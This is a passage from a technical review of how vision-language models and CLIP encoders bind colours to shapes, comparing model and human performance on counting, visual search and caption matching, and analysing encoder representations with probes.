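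Identical objects might also be hard because of the instructions, which required the models to describe each object and then give the total. Once a model has written "green heart", its text shows that it has covered the heart. But if it has written "red circle" five times, the text doesn't show which circles it has covered, and it could easily skip one or count one twice. That would be a failure of serial processing, whereas Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors to a lack of serial processing.

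Later work with the same four kinds of image casts doubt on the pattern itself. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on images of up to nine objects, and identical objects were not clearly the hardest to count for any of them. Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate of the four, counted correctly in 90.6% of images with identical objects, 79.3% of those in which everything differed and 67.0% of those with one colour and varied shapes. If overlap between the objects' features were the main cause of miscounts, accuracy should have been lowest for identical objects.

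Some miscounts may happen after a model has distinguished the objects. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-32B to count up to 20 black stones on a small Go board that also held white ones. Its answers became unreliable beyond about five stones. The researchers then trained a simple decoder to detect black stones from the vision encoder's output, and the sum of its detections was off by less than 0.1 on average. They conclude that the model detects the stones but fails when converting a quantity into a number word.

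The decoder's detections were added up outside the model, so this result shows that the encoder represented the stones, but not that the model had a total. In a second experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a small model on images of up to 49 stones, and it could never name a larger number correctly. But for most numbers from 50 to 99, it could usually tell whether the number of stones in an image matched the number of characters in a list. If larger models fail in the same way, a miscount may be neither a binding error nor a failure to tell objects apart.

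People don't seem to benefit from variety as the 2024 models did. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of increasing color variety on numerosity estimation and counting*, showed 30 people circles for 300 milliseconds and asked how many there were. Eight colours made the circles seem slightly more numerous than one colour did, but the estimates were no more precise. Another 30 people counted at their own pace. Colours scattered at random slowed them by a few per cent and had no clear effect on accuracy. Colour helped only when circles of the same colour were next to each other, and then mainly in the largest displays. The comparison is rough, because Li and colleagues used at least 12 circles, well above the point where the models began to fail, and didn't vary the shapes.

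### Feature triplets

The scene description task comes closest to a direct test of binding, because the models had to report the colour and shape of every object. The flat images contained 10 to 15 objects and the 3D scenes 8 to 12. For the flat images, the prompt named 15 possible shapes and 15 possible colours and asked for a list of the objects with no other text.

Campbell and colleagues predicted that errors would depend on the number of feature triplets in the image. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, where the first two share a color and the last two share a shape.

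In a compositional code, the units for green, yellow, X and triangle would all be active. The image contains three of the four possible combinations of these colours and shapes, and the missing one is a yellow X. The list of features doesn't rule it out, so a model that has lost the pairings between colours and shapes may report it.

As predicted, the models made more errors when there were more triplets, with both flat and 3D objects. They also made more errors when there were more objects. The text-to-image models also made more errors with more triplets when Campbell and colleagues asked them to draw such scenes.

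Random exchanges of colour would not produce this result. An exchange changes the description only if the two objects differ in both colour and shape. All three pairs meet this condition when the objects have nothing in common, but in the triplet only the green X and the yellow triangle do. Random exchanges would therefore cause fewer errors when objects share features. The models made more errors, so objects with shared features must be harder for them to represent accurately, as the interference account predicts. Haputhanthri and colleagues later found more direct evidence for this account. When a VLM searched for a target, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

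People make binding errors even without triplets. They recombined the features of Treisman and Schmidt's letter displays, such as a green N, a red X and a blue S, which contained none. But shared features seem to make the task harder for people too. The psychologists Goldfarb and Treisman showed people strings of letters such as XOOX in alternating red and green, and asked whether there were more Xs, more red letters or the same number of both. Any three letters in this string form a triplet. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Study Shows Limits on Brain's Ability to Perceive Multifeatured Objects*, people answered faster and more accurately when colours and letters were paired consistently. However, they were comparing numbers, so their mistakes do not show that they saw any letter in the wrong colour.

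The models' errors were not necessarily binding errors either. Campbell and colleagues measured the edit distance between the model's description and the correct one, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Suppose that each missing, added or altered object counts as one change. For the image with the green X, the green triangle and the yellow triangle, three different mistakes then get the same score:

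| Model's description | Mistake | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Green X, green triangle, yellow X | Binding error | 1 |
| Green X, green triangle | Omission | 1 |
| Green X, green triangle, orange triangle | Wrong colour | 1 |

Some of the errors were probably misidentified colours, since the options included similar ones such as red, magenta and salmon, or green, lime and olive. Such mistakes should be about as common with few triplets as with many, so they don't explain the rise in errors.

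Omissions could explain why the models described scenes with more triplets less accurately. Campbell and colleagues varied the number of triplets by changing how many colours and shapes a scene contained, so scenes with many triplets tended to contain more objects that looked alike. If the models merged or skipped similar objects, as they may have done when counting, their descriptions of these scenes would be worse even if they never joined a colour to the wrong shape.

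Researchers could use the models' descriptions to check whether the errors are illusory conjunctions. They could compare the number of reported objects whose colour and shape both occur in the scene, but never together, with the number that include a feature absent from the scene. The human experiments corrected for guessing in a similar way. Campbell and colleagues analysed only the total distance, so their result is good evidence that shared features cause errors but weaker evidence that those errors are illusory conjunctions.

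### From errors to a compositional code

Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors imply a compositional code, since objects in a conjunctive code would not interfere with one another. They could not examine the four models' internal representations, so their argument depends entirely on the models' answers.

It therefore needs errors that are clearly binding errors, and neither a wrong count nor an edit distance identifies them. The effect of triplets does suggest that objects that share features have overlapping representations. But representations also overlap in a coarse code, so the overlap doesn't require a purely compositional code.

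The inference affects how one would try to improve the models. Campbell and colleagues expect that extra training on scenes with many objects would reduce binding errors only by making the models' representations less compositional, so the models would generalise less well. They prefer letting models attend to objects one at a time, or giving each object its own slot in the representation.

### One image or several

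In their last experiment, Campbell and colleagues kept the problem the same and changed how many objects appeared in each image. Each of the 200 problems had a source pair and two target pairs of coloured shapes. The models had to choose the target pair with the same relations as the source pair. For example, if the objects in the source pair had the same shape but different colours, so did the objects in the correct target pair. In one condition the models received all three pairs in a single image, and in the other a separate image for each pair. The researchers also asked the models to list the colour and shape of all six objects.

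| Model | Analogy, one image | Analogy, separate images | All features, one image | All features, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91% | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4v gained the most from separate images, while Claude had almost no room to improve. All four models also became 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate at saying whether the two objects in a pair had the same colour or shape.

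Huang and colleagues describe a similar finding by Zhang and colleagues, who used Raven's matrices, which are puzzles made of a grid of patterns. When they asked a VLM about one cell, it described a triangle with an X inside, which combined parts of two neighbouring cells. Such errors became less common when the researchers cut the grid into separate images. This example shows a binding error more clearly than the edit distances do, because the parts can be traced to particular places in the image.

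Gemini's low score on the analogies needs a different explanation, because it listed all the features correctly from the single image and so could recover which colour went with which shape. It still chose the right pair only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Using separate images raised this to 60%, but the difference may be chance (the 95% confidence intervals were 49–64% and 53–67%). Gemini's main difficulty was probably with the analogy itself.

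Gemini also did worse when Campbell and colleagues asked for one feature of one object in the single image (81%) than when they asked for all of them. So did GPT-4o (86% against 97%). This may be because a one-word answer gives a model less opportunity to work through the image than a written list does.

Separate images reduce the number of objects in view, but they also remove the need to work out which shapes belong to "the pair on the bottom left" and may give each shape more patch tokens. The improvement is therefore consistent with a capacity limit, but it could partly come from easier localisation or finer detail.

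GPT-4v's better performance with separate images is harder to reconcile with a division between parts of the system. To solve an analogy from separate images, a model has to compare the source pair in one image with the target pairs in two others. GPT-4v, GPT-4o and Claude did this correctly at least 99% of the time, so a single process must have been able to use information from all three images. If GPT-4v's errors on the single image had come from failing to combine separately held contents, spreading the same six objects over three images should not have made the problem easier.

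## Visual search and counting in newer models and in people

Campbell and colleagues compared their models with people who had seen different images, and reported overall accuracy, which does not separate missed targets from false reports. Later experiments have tested models and people on the same images and reported the two kinds of error separately. They also cover newer models, some of which find conjunction targets almost every time.

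### The same images for people and models

The largest comparison is *Human-Like Attention?*, which a group at Delft University of Technology published in August 2026. It tested 1,250 people recruited online and three lightweight Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B). The target was always a plain yellow square, or a plain yellow cube in 3D scenes, and half of the images contained one. The nine kinds of search used different distractors, and each image held between 4 and 256 items. People could look at the image until they answered, while the models had to answer 0 or 1 without writing out any reasoning first.

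When the target was the only yellow item in the image, the models were wrong less than 5% of the time, regardless of the number of items. They were also good at finding the only square among circles, though less so in large 3D scenes. Conjunction search was much harder, and error rates reached 40–50% in large displays with three kinds of distractor.

The group then ranked the nine searches, in 2D and in 3D, by difficulty. The models' error rates correlated with people's error rates at 0.82 and with people's response times at 0.91, so the models mostly failed on the searches that slowed people down. Two quite different systems could produce much the same ranking without sharing a mechanism, because a target that looks like its distractors is hard to find for any observer with imperfect information.

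In one case, people and the models differed on which of two searches was harder. Both searches had a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares, and one also had blue circles. People found the version with blue circles easier, probably because they could ignore everything blue and had fewer yellow circles left to check (42 instead of 64 in a display of 128 items), but it was harder for the models. The Delft group explains that a model that answers in one pass can't pick out the yellow items and then look at them again. A network with many layers could perhaps do both steps in a single pass, but these three apparently didn't.

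Burden and colleagues had earlier compared models with 90 people. They limited people's viewing time to about 1.5 seconds so that they could compare accuracy instead of speed. The task was to find a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, and say which quarter of the image it was in. When the target had its own colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, with no decline up to 99 distractors. When all the digits had the same colour, its accuracy fell as distractors were added (a correlation of −0.27). The correlation was similar (−0.24) when only its combination of colour and shape set the target apart.

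The 2024 tests lacked the single-colour search as a control. If matching shapes to colours were the main difficulty, GPT-4o's accuracy should have fallen much faster in the colour-and-shape search than in the single-colour search. Burden and colleagues count both searches as binding, since a 2 and a 5 consist of similar strokes in different arrangements. That is reasonable, but it means a decline in conjunction search need not involve colours.

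Matching colour to shape may still add some difficulty. Burden and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on the single-colour search, and it improved at that task and at finding a T among Ls, but not at the colour-and-shape search. Practice with shapes alone apparently did not remove all of the difficulty.

### Reasoning tokens instead of reaction times

People who can take their time rarely make mistakes in visual search, so psychologists usually measure how long they take. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (June 2026), Farahnaz Wick used the number of tokens a model writes before it answers as a substitute for response time. A model that checks items one by one in its reasoning should write more when there are more items.

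The conjunction target was a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The table gives accuracy with 32 letters and the number of extra tokens for each added letter, for the models with a clear slope.

| Model | Accuracy, 32 letters | Extra tokens, target present | Extra tokens, target absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | – | – |
| o4-mini | 54% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 90% | – | – |
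| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% | 2.76 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 4.98 | 2.94 |

GPT-4o and o4-mini had fallen to chance, which was 50%. There were 50 displays with 32 letters, so a score of 98% means one mistake. In feature search, where the red T was among black Ts, all the models scored perfectly and wrote hardly any more for larger displays.

GPT-5.5 comes closest to the human pattern. Wick compared its token counts with a public set of about 76,000 human trials, and the two correlated at 0.73 across the different kinds of display. The extra tokens for larger displays were probably not due to the difficulty of making out more small letters. When Wick blurred the images, GPT-5.5 still found the target, and it wrote no more for mildly blurred letters than for sharp ones.

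Token counts are a rougher measure than reaction times because they depend on how a company has trained a model to reason, and some models may write more about busier images. Opus 4.8 varies how much it reasons and typically used about five tokens per display, so its slopes mean little. But it found a conjunction target among 32 letters with almost no written reasoning, while GPT-4o was at chance, so whatever limited GPT-4o does not limit every model that answers quickly.

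Unlike people, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 increased their effort more with each extra item when the target was present than when it was absent. They may have used tokens to confirm a target once they had found it, and stopped early when they had not. In the human data, each extra item added 9.2 milliseconds to response time when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent, as one would expect if people have to check more of the display before they can say no.

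The reversal disappeared when Wick removed the colours and asked for a black T among black Ls. GPT-5.5 then wrote 12.5 extra tokens per item when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, which is the same order as in people, with a similar ratio. Perhaps colour had let GPT-5.5 rule out a red T without going through the whole display.

### False alarms and misses

If models fail at search because of illusory conjunctions, they should often report a target that isn't there, which is a false alarm. A simple calculation shows how false alarms and misses should change with the size of the display. Suppose each distractor has a small probability p of turning into the target through a wrong combination, independently of the others. With n distractors, the probability of at least one false target is

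P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3%, the chance of a false alarm from illusory conjunctions is about 1% for 4 distractors, 9% for 32 and 54% for 256. Misses should stay rare even in large displays, because a model would miss a real target only if the target lost one of its features and no distractor turned into a false target.

The table sets four searches against this prediction.

| Search | Could features in the image combine into the target? | Missed targets | False alarms |
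|---|---|---|---|
| Delft: yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares | Yes | 9% or fewer | Over 50% at 256 items |
| Delft: plain yellow cube among blue cubes, yellow spheres and textured yellow cubes | Yes | Up to 79% | Almost none |
| Delft: plain yellow square among textured yellow squares | No | About 50% at 256 items | Almost none |
| Wick: red T among red Ls and black Ts (GPT-4o) | Yes | Nearly all at 32 letters | Almost none |

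The search in the top row fits well. False alarms became common only when "yellow" and "square" were both in the image, on different objects. When all the distractors were yellow circles, the models were highly accurate, and when all of them were blue squares, they made hardly any errors. These results count against the objection, which Donk made about people, that the models had only misperceived single objects, for example by taking a yellow circle for a square. Treisman and Schmidt made the same comparison with their letters, and it is the best evidence in these experiments that models fail at binding.

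It still doesn't show that the models represented a yellow square, because they might have detected both features without combining them. Either way, they would have failed to pair each color with the right shape. Researchers could also ask where the target was and check whether the models consistently pointed to a yellow circle next to a blue square.

The Delft group instead suggests that the models fall back on a fixed answer when a display becomes too complex. This would account for the opposite errors in the search for the plain cube among three kinds of distractor. There the models missed targets but gave almost no false alarms, even though features could combine into a target in even more ways. The misses probably have to do with texture. The models also missed about half the targets when texture was the only difference between the target and the distractors, and that search doesn't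 require matching features.

Wick's conjunction search has the same structure as the search in the top row, but the weaker models made the opposite mistake. GPT-4o must have answered "no" to almost every large display. If it had been combining the features of red Ls and black Ts into red Ts, it should have answered "yes" to many of them.

The direction of the errors depends partly on how readily a model says yes. Psychologists separate this readiness from the ability to tell the two kinds of display apart, which they measure as

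d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the proportion of targets found, F is the proportion of target-absent displays that get a false alarm, and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An observer with H = 91% and F = 50% has a d′ of 1.34. So does an observer with H = 50% and F = 9%, who has equally good information but needs more of it before saying yes.

GPT-4o's misses are therefore compatible with a binding problem, if it says "no" when in doubt, but they are not evidence for one.

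False alarms have other causes too. Wick also asked models whether a display contained a tilted bar. When all the bars were vertical, Opus 4.8 wrongly reported a tilted bar on 49 of 100 displays, even though there was no tilt for it to move from one bar to another. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on this task, though it wrote far more when all the bars were vertical.

*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) classifies reports of absent objects separately from errors of attribute binding, because a model can report something absent while matching every colour and shape correctly. Such reports can be very common. In *HoloCount*, Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026) asked models to count things that were not in the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered zero only 55% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did so 96% of the time. A high rate of false alarms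 is therefore not enough to show binding errors without the kind of comparison used in the human experiments.

Interference between similar objects can make the same model miss objects that are present and report objects that are absent. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) used images of single objects to measure how similar three open models' internal vectors were for different coloured shapes. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors. The researchers then asked the models to find a target, such as a purple heart, among 2 to 40 shapes. The models made both errors more often when the distractor most similar to the target had a vector closer to the target's. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was −0.90 or stronger when the target was present, and between −0.69 and −0.88 when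 it was absent.

Savietto and colleagues call the false reports illusory conjunctions. They may be right, but Donk's objection applies to these reports. If the closest distractor is a purple star, a model might mistake the star itself for a heart, even if the image contains no blue heart. A better test would compare images containing a purple star and a blue heart with images containing a purple star and a blue circle. Only the first kind contains both "purple" and "heart", so more false alarms there would suggest recombination.

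The experiment by Burden and colleagues can't be used to answer this question, because every image contained the target. A wrong answer meant choosing the wrong quarter of the image, which could result from either a false target or a guess.

The false alarms in the Delft group's simple conjunction search closely fit illusory conjunctions, and the results from the three open models partly fit them. The misses of GPT-4o and o4-mini don't fit, and neither do the errors with texture and tilt. So at least some of what researchers have called binding errors in search is probably something else.

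### Counting one object after another

An inability to go through an image item by item could explain why models fail at search and counting, even if they never combine features wrongly. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*. They used people's reaction times to estimate how much serial processing a task requires, and predicted that models would be least accurate on the tasks where people were slowest.

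The prediction held in three areas. In a task that covered 37 geometric concepts, people and models had to find the odd one out among six figures, and the correlation between people's reaction times and the models' accuracy was −0.73. The correlation was −0.88 across angles of rotation when the task was to judge whether two letters, one of them rotated, were the same or mirror images. The models were also worst at counting in the conditions where people took longest. Mentally rotating a letter has little to do with matching colours to shapes, so a cause that covers all three areas would have to be broader than binding.

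For the counting task, Budny and colleagues made images of one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes either overlapped or lay apart, and they either shared one colour or each had its own. People slowed down when the shapes overlapped but stayed fairly accurate, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply. Giving each overlapping shape its own colour helped the models a good deal but did not make people reliably faster or more accurate.

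Budny and colleagues suggest that colours help because models work step by step in text. A model can use the colours as labels to keep its place. This supports the suspicion that the 2024 models counted varied objects best because their written lists were easier to follow.

The researchers also tested the idea by giving models more ways to work serially. Models trained to reason in text reached 99.7% when the shapes were separate and had different colours. OpenAI's o3, which can crop and rotate images as it reasons, reached 100% whenever the shapes were separate, even if they had the same colour. Neither method helped significantly with overlapping shapes. A crop can't isolate a shape that lies partly under another, and the model still has to work out which edges belong to which shape.

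Even simple visual aids that help a model go through an image in order can improve counting and search. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* tested models on images with three horizontal lines drawn across them and told the models to scan strip by strip. GPT-4o's accuracy at counting 10 to 20 objects in flat images rose from 12% to 39%. Its search score, which combines accuracy on images with and without a target, rose from 0.48 to 0.73 out of 1. Telling the models to reason step by step was not enough without the lines. The lines did not change the objects or their features, so GPT-4o must have been able to extract more information from the image than it usually did.

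Wick also included a counting task, with one to four black Ts among black Ls in displays of up to 32 letters. Opus 4.8 gave the exact number 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%, though GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote over a thousand tokens to do so. The experiment doesn't quite support Wick's conclusion that the models stay accurate where people would lose count, since there were never more than four targets and Wick collected no human data for the task. It does show that the models could pick out several Ts among many similar letters without missing any.

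### What the strongest models can do

The best models are no longer limited to about five objects when the objects are simple and spaced apart. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in October 2026 on images of black dots. They estimated how many dots each model could count before its rate of exact answers fell below 80%. The table also shows how often four of the models gave the exact count for photographs.

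| Model | Dots counted reliably | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 24% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 59% | 14% |

The figures for dots are uncertain (the 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from 50 to 200), but the differences between models are very large. The Gemini models reason in hidden tokens before they answer, rather than counting at a glance, and Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used about 3,100 of these tokens for 150 dots. This reasoning is serial processing of some kind, or at least leaves plenty of room for it.

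Photographs remain much harder, and with 61 to 80 objects even the two Gemini models were exactly right only about 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues also had the models put a numbered tag on each object, which showed where the counts went wrong. In the crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro left about 29% of the objects untagged and tagged fewer than 2% twice. It also put some tags where there was no object. A model that skips objects has trouble keeping track of them or seeing detail, and nothing suggests that it has moved features from one object to another.

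Deng and colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary and crowded images in July 2026. The large open model Qwen3.5-397B correctly answered about 93% of simple counting questions and about 90% of those about objects of a particular colour, which required it to connect colours with objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on images packed with symbols, where 49% of its answers were exactly right and 79% were within 5% of the true number.

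Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which both already have successors, make almost no mistakes in conjunction search with 32 letters. The 256-item displays that the lightweight models failed on would be a harder test.

People still do far better than models when counting depends on working out which parts of an image show the same object. Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 546 photographs with mirrors and glass for *PhysCount*, in which the same object, such as a cat, might appear both directly and as a reflection. For each set of objects, they asked how many were visible, how many there really were, how many were reflections and how many appeared in both ways. Five people answered every question about a set correctly 96% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of 40 models, did so 13% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 3%.

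Some of these failures are ordinary miscounts. Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by an average of 2.7 even when it only had to count everything visible, and the typical answer was about 11. Sharper images improved single answers but did little for complete sets of related answers. Lu and colleagues improved results markedly by asking a model the related questions about the same image together instead of one at a time. As with the horizontal lines, the models could use more of the image than their separate answers had suggested.

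## Image encoders that hold binding information their summaries lose

Some of the errors in search and counting seem to arise after the vision encoder has processed the image. Researchers can test this by checking whether the encoder's output contains information about which colour goes with which shape. They have done much of this work on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, whose image encoder many VLMs use.

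CLIP itself doesn't answer in text. One encoder turns an image x into a single vector f(x), and another turns a caption y into a single vector q(y) of the same length. The score for a match is the cosine of the angle between the two:

s(x, y) = f(x)·q(y) / (|f(x)| |q(y)|)

To choose a caption for an image, CLIP computes this score for every option and picks the caption with the highest one. It learned from 400 million captioned images. Training adjusted both encoders so that an image scored higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the same batch.

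### Swapped captions

If an image shows a red square and a blue circle, CLIP often can't tell the right caption from "a blue square and a red circle". Two papers from 2022 established this weakness.

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on rendered images of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, with five descriptions to choose from for each image. CLIP chose correctly for 92% of images with one object and 31% of images with two. For a red cube and a yellow sphere, the options might be "red cube", the recombinations "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and two others such as "blue sphere". A model that detected the colours and shapes but not their pairings could rule out only the last two. Guessing among the other three, it would be right a third of the time, which is close to CLIP's score. Only 1.5% of CLIP's wrong answers had both the wrong colour and the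 wrong shape.

However, CLIP was right only 7% of the time when the correct answer was a brown cube or a green cylinder. Random guessing among the three would have done better, so CLIP must have been biased towards some of the wrong combinations.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar weakness with photographs. Models had to choose between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP was right in 62% of 28,748 cases, when guessing would give 50%. Two other models that match images with captions, BLIP and X-VLM, reached 88% and 87%, so not all such models share the weakness.

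Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace binding errors to what training rewards. A model can pick the right caption for a photograph from thousands while rarely having to use which adjective goes with which noun, because few other captions mention the same things. The researchers tested this by shuffling the words of the captions, or by cutting the images into nine pieces and shuffling those, and most models still found the right match nearly as often as before. To correct this, the researchers added captions with shuffled words to the training as wrong answers, which rewards a model for learning the pairings.

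### What each vector contains

CLIP might choose the wrong caption because its vectors lack the pairings, or because the image and caption vectors represent them differently. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used probes to distinguish between these explanations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal vectors without changing the model. Each probe in this study was linear and predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as a cube, in a scene with two objects.

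| Scenes | CLIP's choice between right and swapped caption | Probe on image vector | Probe on caption vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 58% | 96% | 100% |
| Animals with varied colours or textures | 50% | 95% | 100% |

A probe that detected only which two colours were present would be right half the time, so 50% is a fairer baseline than the 12% expected from guessing blindly among eight colours. The probes did much better than 50%, so both vectors contain the pairings.

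Image vectors contain less binding information in crowded scenes. Probe accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many, while accuracy on captions stayed above 80%. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained a probe to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, though CLIP's own matching was at chance. This is weaker evidence of binding, because adding the red sphere makes red things outnumber cubes, so a vector that recorded only how often each feature occurred could in principle reveal the target.

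The most direct evidence comes from a repair. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders alone and learned a single matrix A, which transforms the caption vector before the comparison with the image:

score = f(x)·A q(y)

They trained the matrix A with swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the right caption over the swapped one rose from 58% to 95% for the simple shapes and from 50% to 94% for the animals. A never operates on the image, so it can't have added information about the image. The image vector must already have contained the pairings in a form that the comparison could use.

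The repair helped less with photographs, raising accuracy on the attribute captions of Yuksekgonul and colleagues only from 63% to 69%. Either misalignment explains less of the problem for photographs, or a single matrix is too simple to correct the misalignment.

### The rule for combining features

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, trace the mismatch to how each encoder builds its vector. They call the mapping from the objects in a scene to the scene's vector the binding function. CLIP has one for images and one for captions, and matching can take the pairings into account only if the two functions agree.

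Both functions are roughly additive. The researchers averaged the vectors of all scenes with a red cube to get a vector for "red cube", and did the same for other objects. The vector for a two-object scene was close to the sum of its two object vectors. On one set of images, these sums explained 84% of the variance when the researchers took position into account.

Uselis and colleagues also edited a scene's vector by subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube. For simple 3D shapes, the result was almost always closest to the vector of the real scene with that change. But when the two objects in the scene shared a colour or shape, the edit succeeded only 38% of the time. The researchers suggest that shared features interfere, as Campbell and colleagues had proposed for models that answer in text.

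A simplified formula shows where the pairing must be. Suppose each object's vector consists of a part for its colour, a part for its shape and a remainder that belongs to the combination:

u(red, square) = c(red) + s(square) + r(red, square)

Without the remainders, a red square and a blue circle would have the same total as a blue square and a red circle, so the pairing has to be in the remainders. The remainders are fairly small, since the features alone explained 71% of the variance in the image vectors. But when the researchers subtracted the feature parts, probes still identified the objects 85% of the time (down from 96%), while their accuracy for single features fell from 94% to 5%.

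The same formula shows how matching can go wrong. For an image of a red square and a blue circle, and two caption vectors of equal length, the right caption beats the swapped one by an amount proportional to

f(x)·[r(red, square) + r(blue, circle) − r(blue, square) − r(red, circle)]

where the remainders are those of the caption encoder. The parts for single colours and shapes have cancelled out. The difference will be reliably positive only if the remainders in the image vector point in similar directions to those in the caption vector, and CLIP's training does little to bring this about.

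If both encoders followed the same general rule for combining a colour with a shape, they might agree anyway. Uselis and colleagues tested for such a rule by training small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of each object's features, then testing them on combinations of features left out of training. At best, the predicted image vectors had the right features 97% of the time but the right objects only 17% of the time. Two other kinds of predictor did no better. The researchers conclude that CLIP's encoders treat each combination more or less as a special case, which would leave the two encoders with no shared rule for new combinations. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on the predictors they tried.

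The matrix A made the encoders agree, but that need not count against this conclusion. The scenes of simple shapes contained only 24 kinds of object, few enough for a matrix to align each one separately, and Koishigarina and colleagues did not test whether the binding carried over to new combinations of colour and shape.

An encoder can compress a scene into one vector and still learn a general rule for binding features to objects. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects, then tested them on objects whose combination of features had never occurred in training. With enough variety in training, the encoders recognized these objects almost perfectly. When there were 400 possible objects, training had to include about half of them. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share included in training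 rose from 30% to 40%.

The successful encoders combined features by something close to multiplication. Suppose red is (1, 2), blue is (3, 1), square is (2, 1) and circle is (1, 4). Adding all four gives (7, 8), whichever colour goes with which shape. Now multiply each object's colour and shape number by number, and then add the objects:

- A red square and a blue circle give (2, 2) + (3, 4) = (5, 6).
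- A blue square and a red circle give (6, 1) + (1, 8) = (7, 9).

The totals now differ, and the rule also works for a colour and shape the model has never seen together. In the experiments, a version that multiplied the features of both objects together fitted even better. Neither CLIP nor DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without captions, showed this structure.

Besides variety, these encoders had the advantage over CLIP that their training included objects with swapped features as wrong answers. This gave them the incentive that Yuksekgonul and colleagues found missing, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety alone would have helped.

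### Summary token and patch tokens

Probe accuracies are hard to compare across scenes, because some scenes leave more uncertainty than others about which features belong together. Huang and colleagues instead measure binding information in bits, by comparing a representation Z with the object code O and the feature code F. In the example with two equally likely pictures, there was one bit of binding information, and a feature list carried none of it.

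Subtracting the information about features matters once the features vary between scenes. Suppose there are two more scenes, with green and yellow in place of red and blue, and all four are equally likely. A feature list now narrows the four possible sets of objects to two, which provides one bit of information, but it still doesn't show which features belong together.

| Representation Z | I(O;Z) | I(F;Z) | Binding beyond features |
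|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Complete list of objects | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last column, I(O;Z|F), is the difference between the other two. The subtraction is valid because the objects determine the features, so Z's information about the objects equals its information about the features plus any further information it gives about the objects once the features are known.

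Huang and colleagues estimate these quantities for a real encoder by training a probe to predict which objects are present. The probe's average loss in bits can't be lower than H(O|Z), the uncertainty about O that remains once Z is known. A weak probe can therefore underestimate I(O;Z), but apart from sampling error, no probe can overestimate it.

The researchers used images with 18 objects, drawn from the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. The uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits, of which 7.0 concerned the features and 32.9 concerned only their binding. They tested the large version of DINOv2, which produces a token for every patch and a summary token for the whole image.

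| Part of the encoder's output | Probe | Information about objects | Binding beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

So the summary token holds less than half of the binding information, assuming the deep network found nearly all that was there. The patch tokens together hold almost all of the binding information.

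The linear probe recovered almost no binding information from the summary token, whereas the linear probes of Koishigarina and colleagues did very well on CLIP. The encoders were different, but the number of objects probably matters more, because a vector that can keep two objects apart may not be able to do so for 18.

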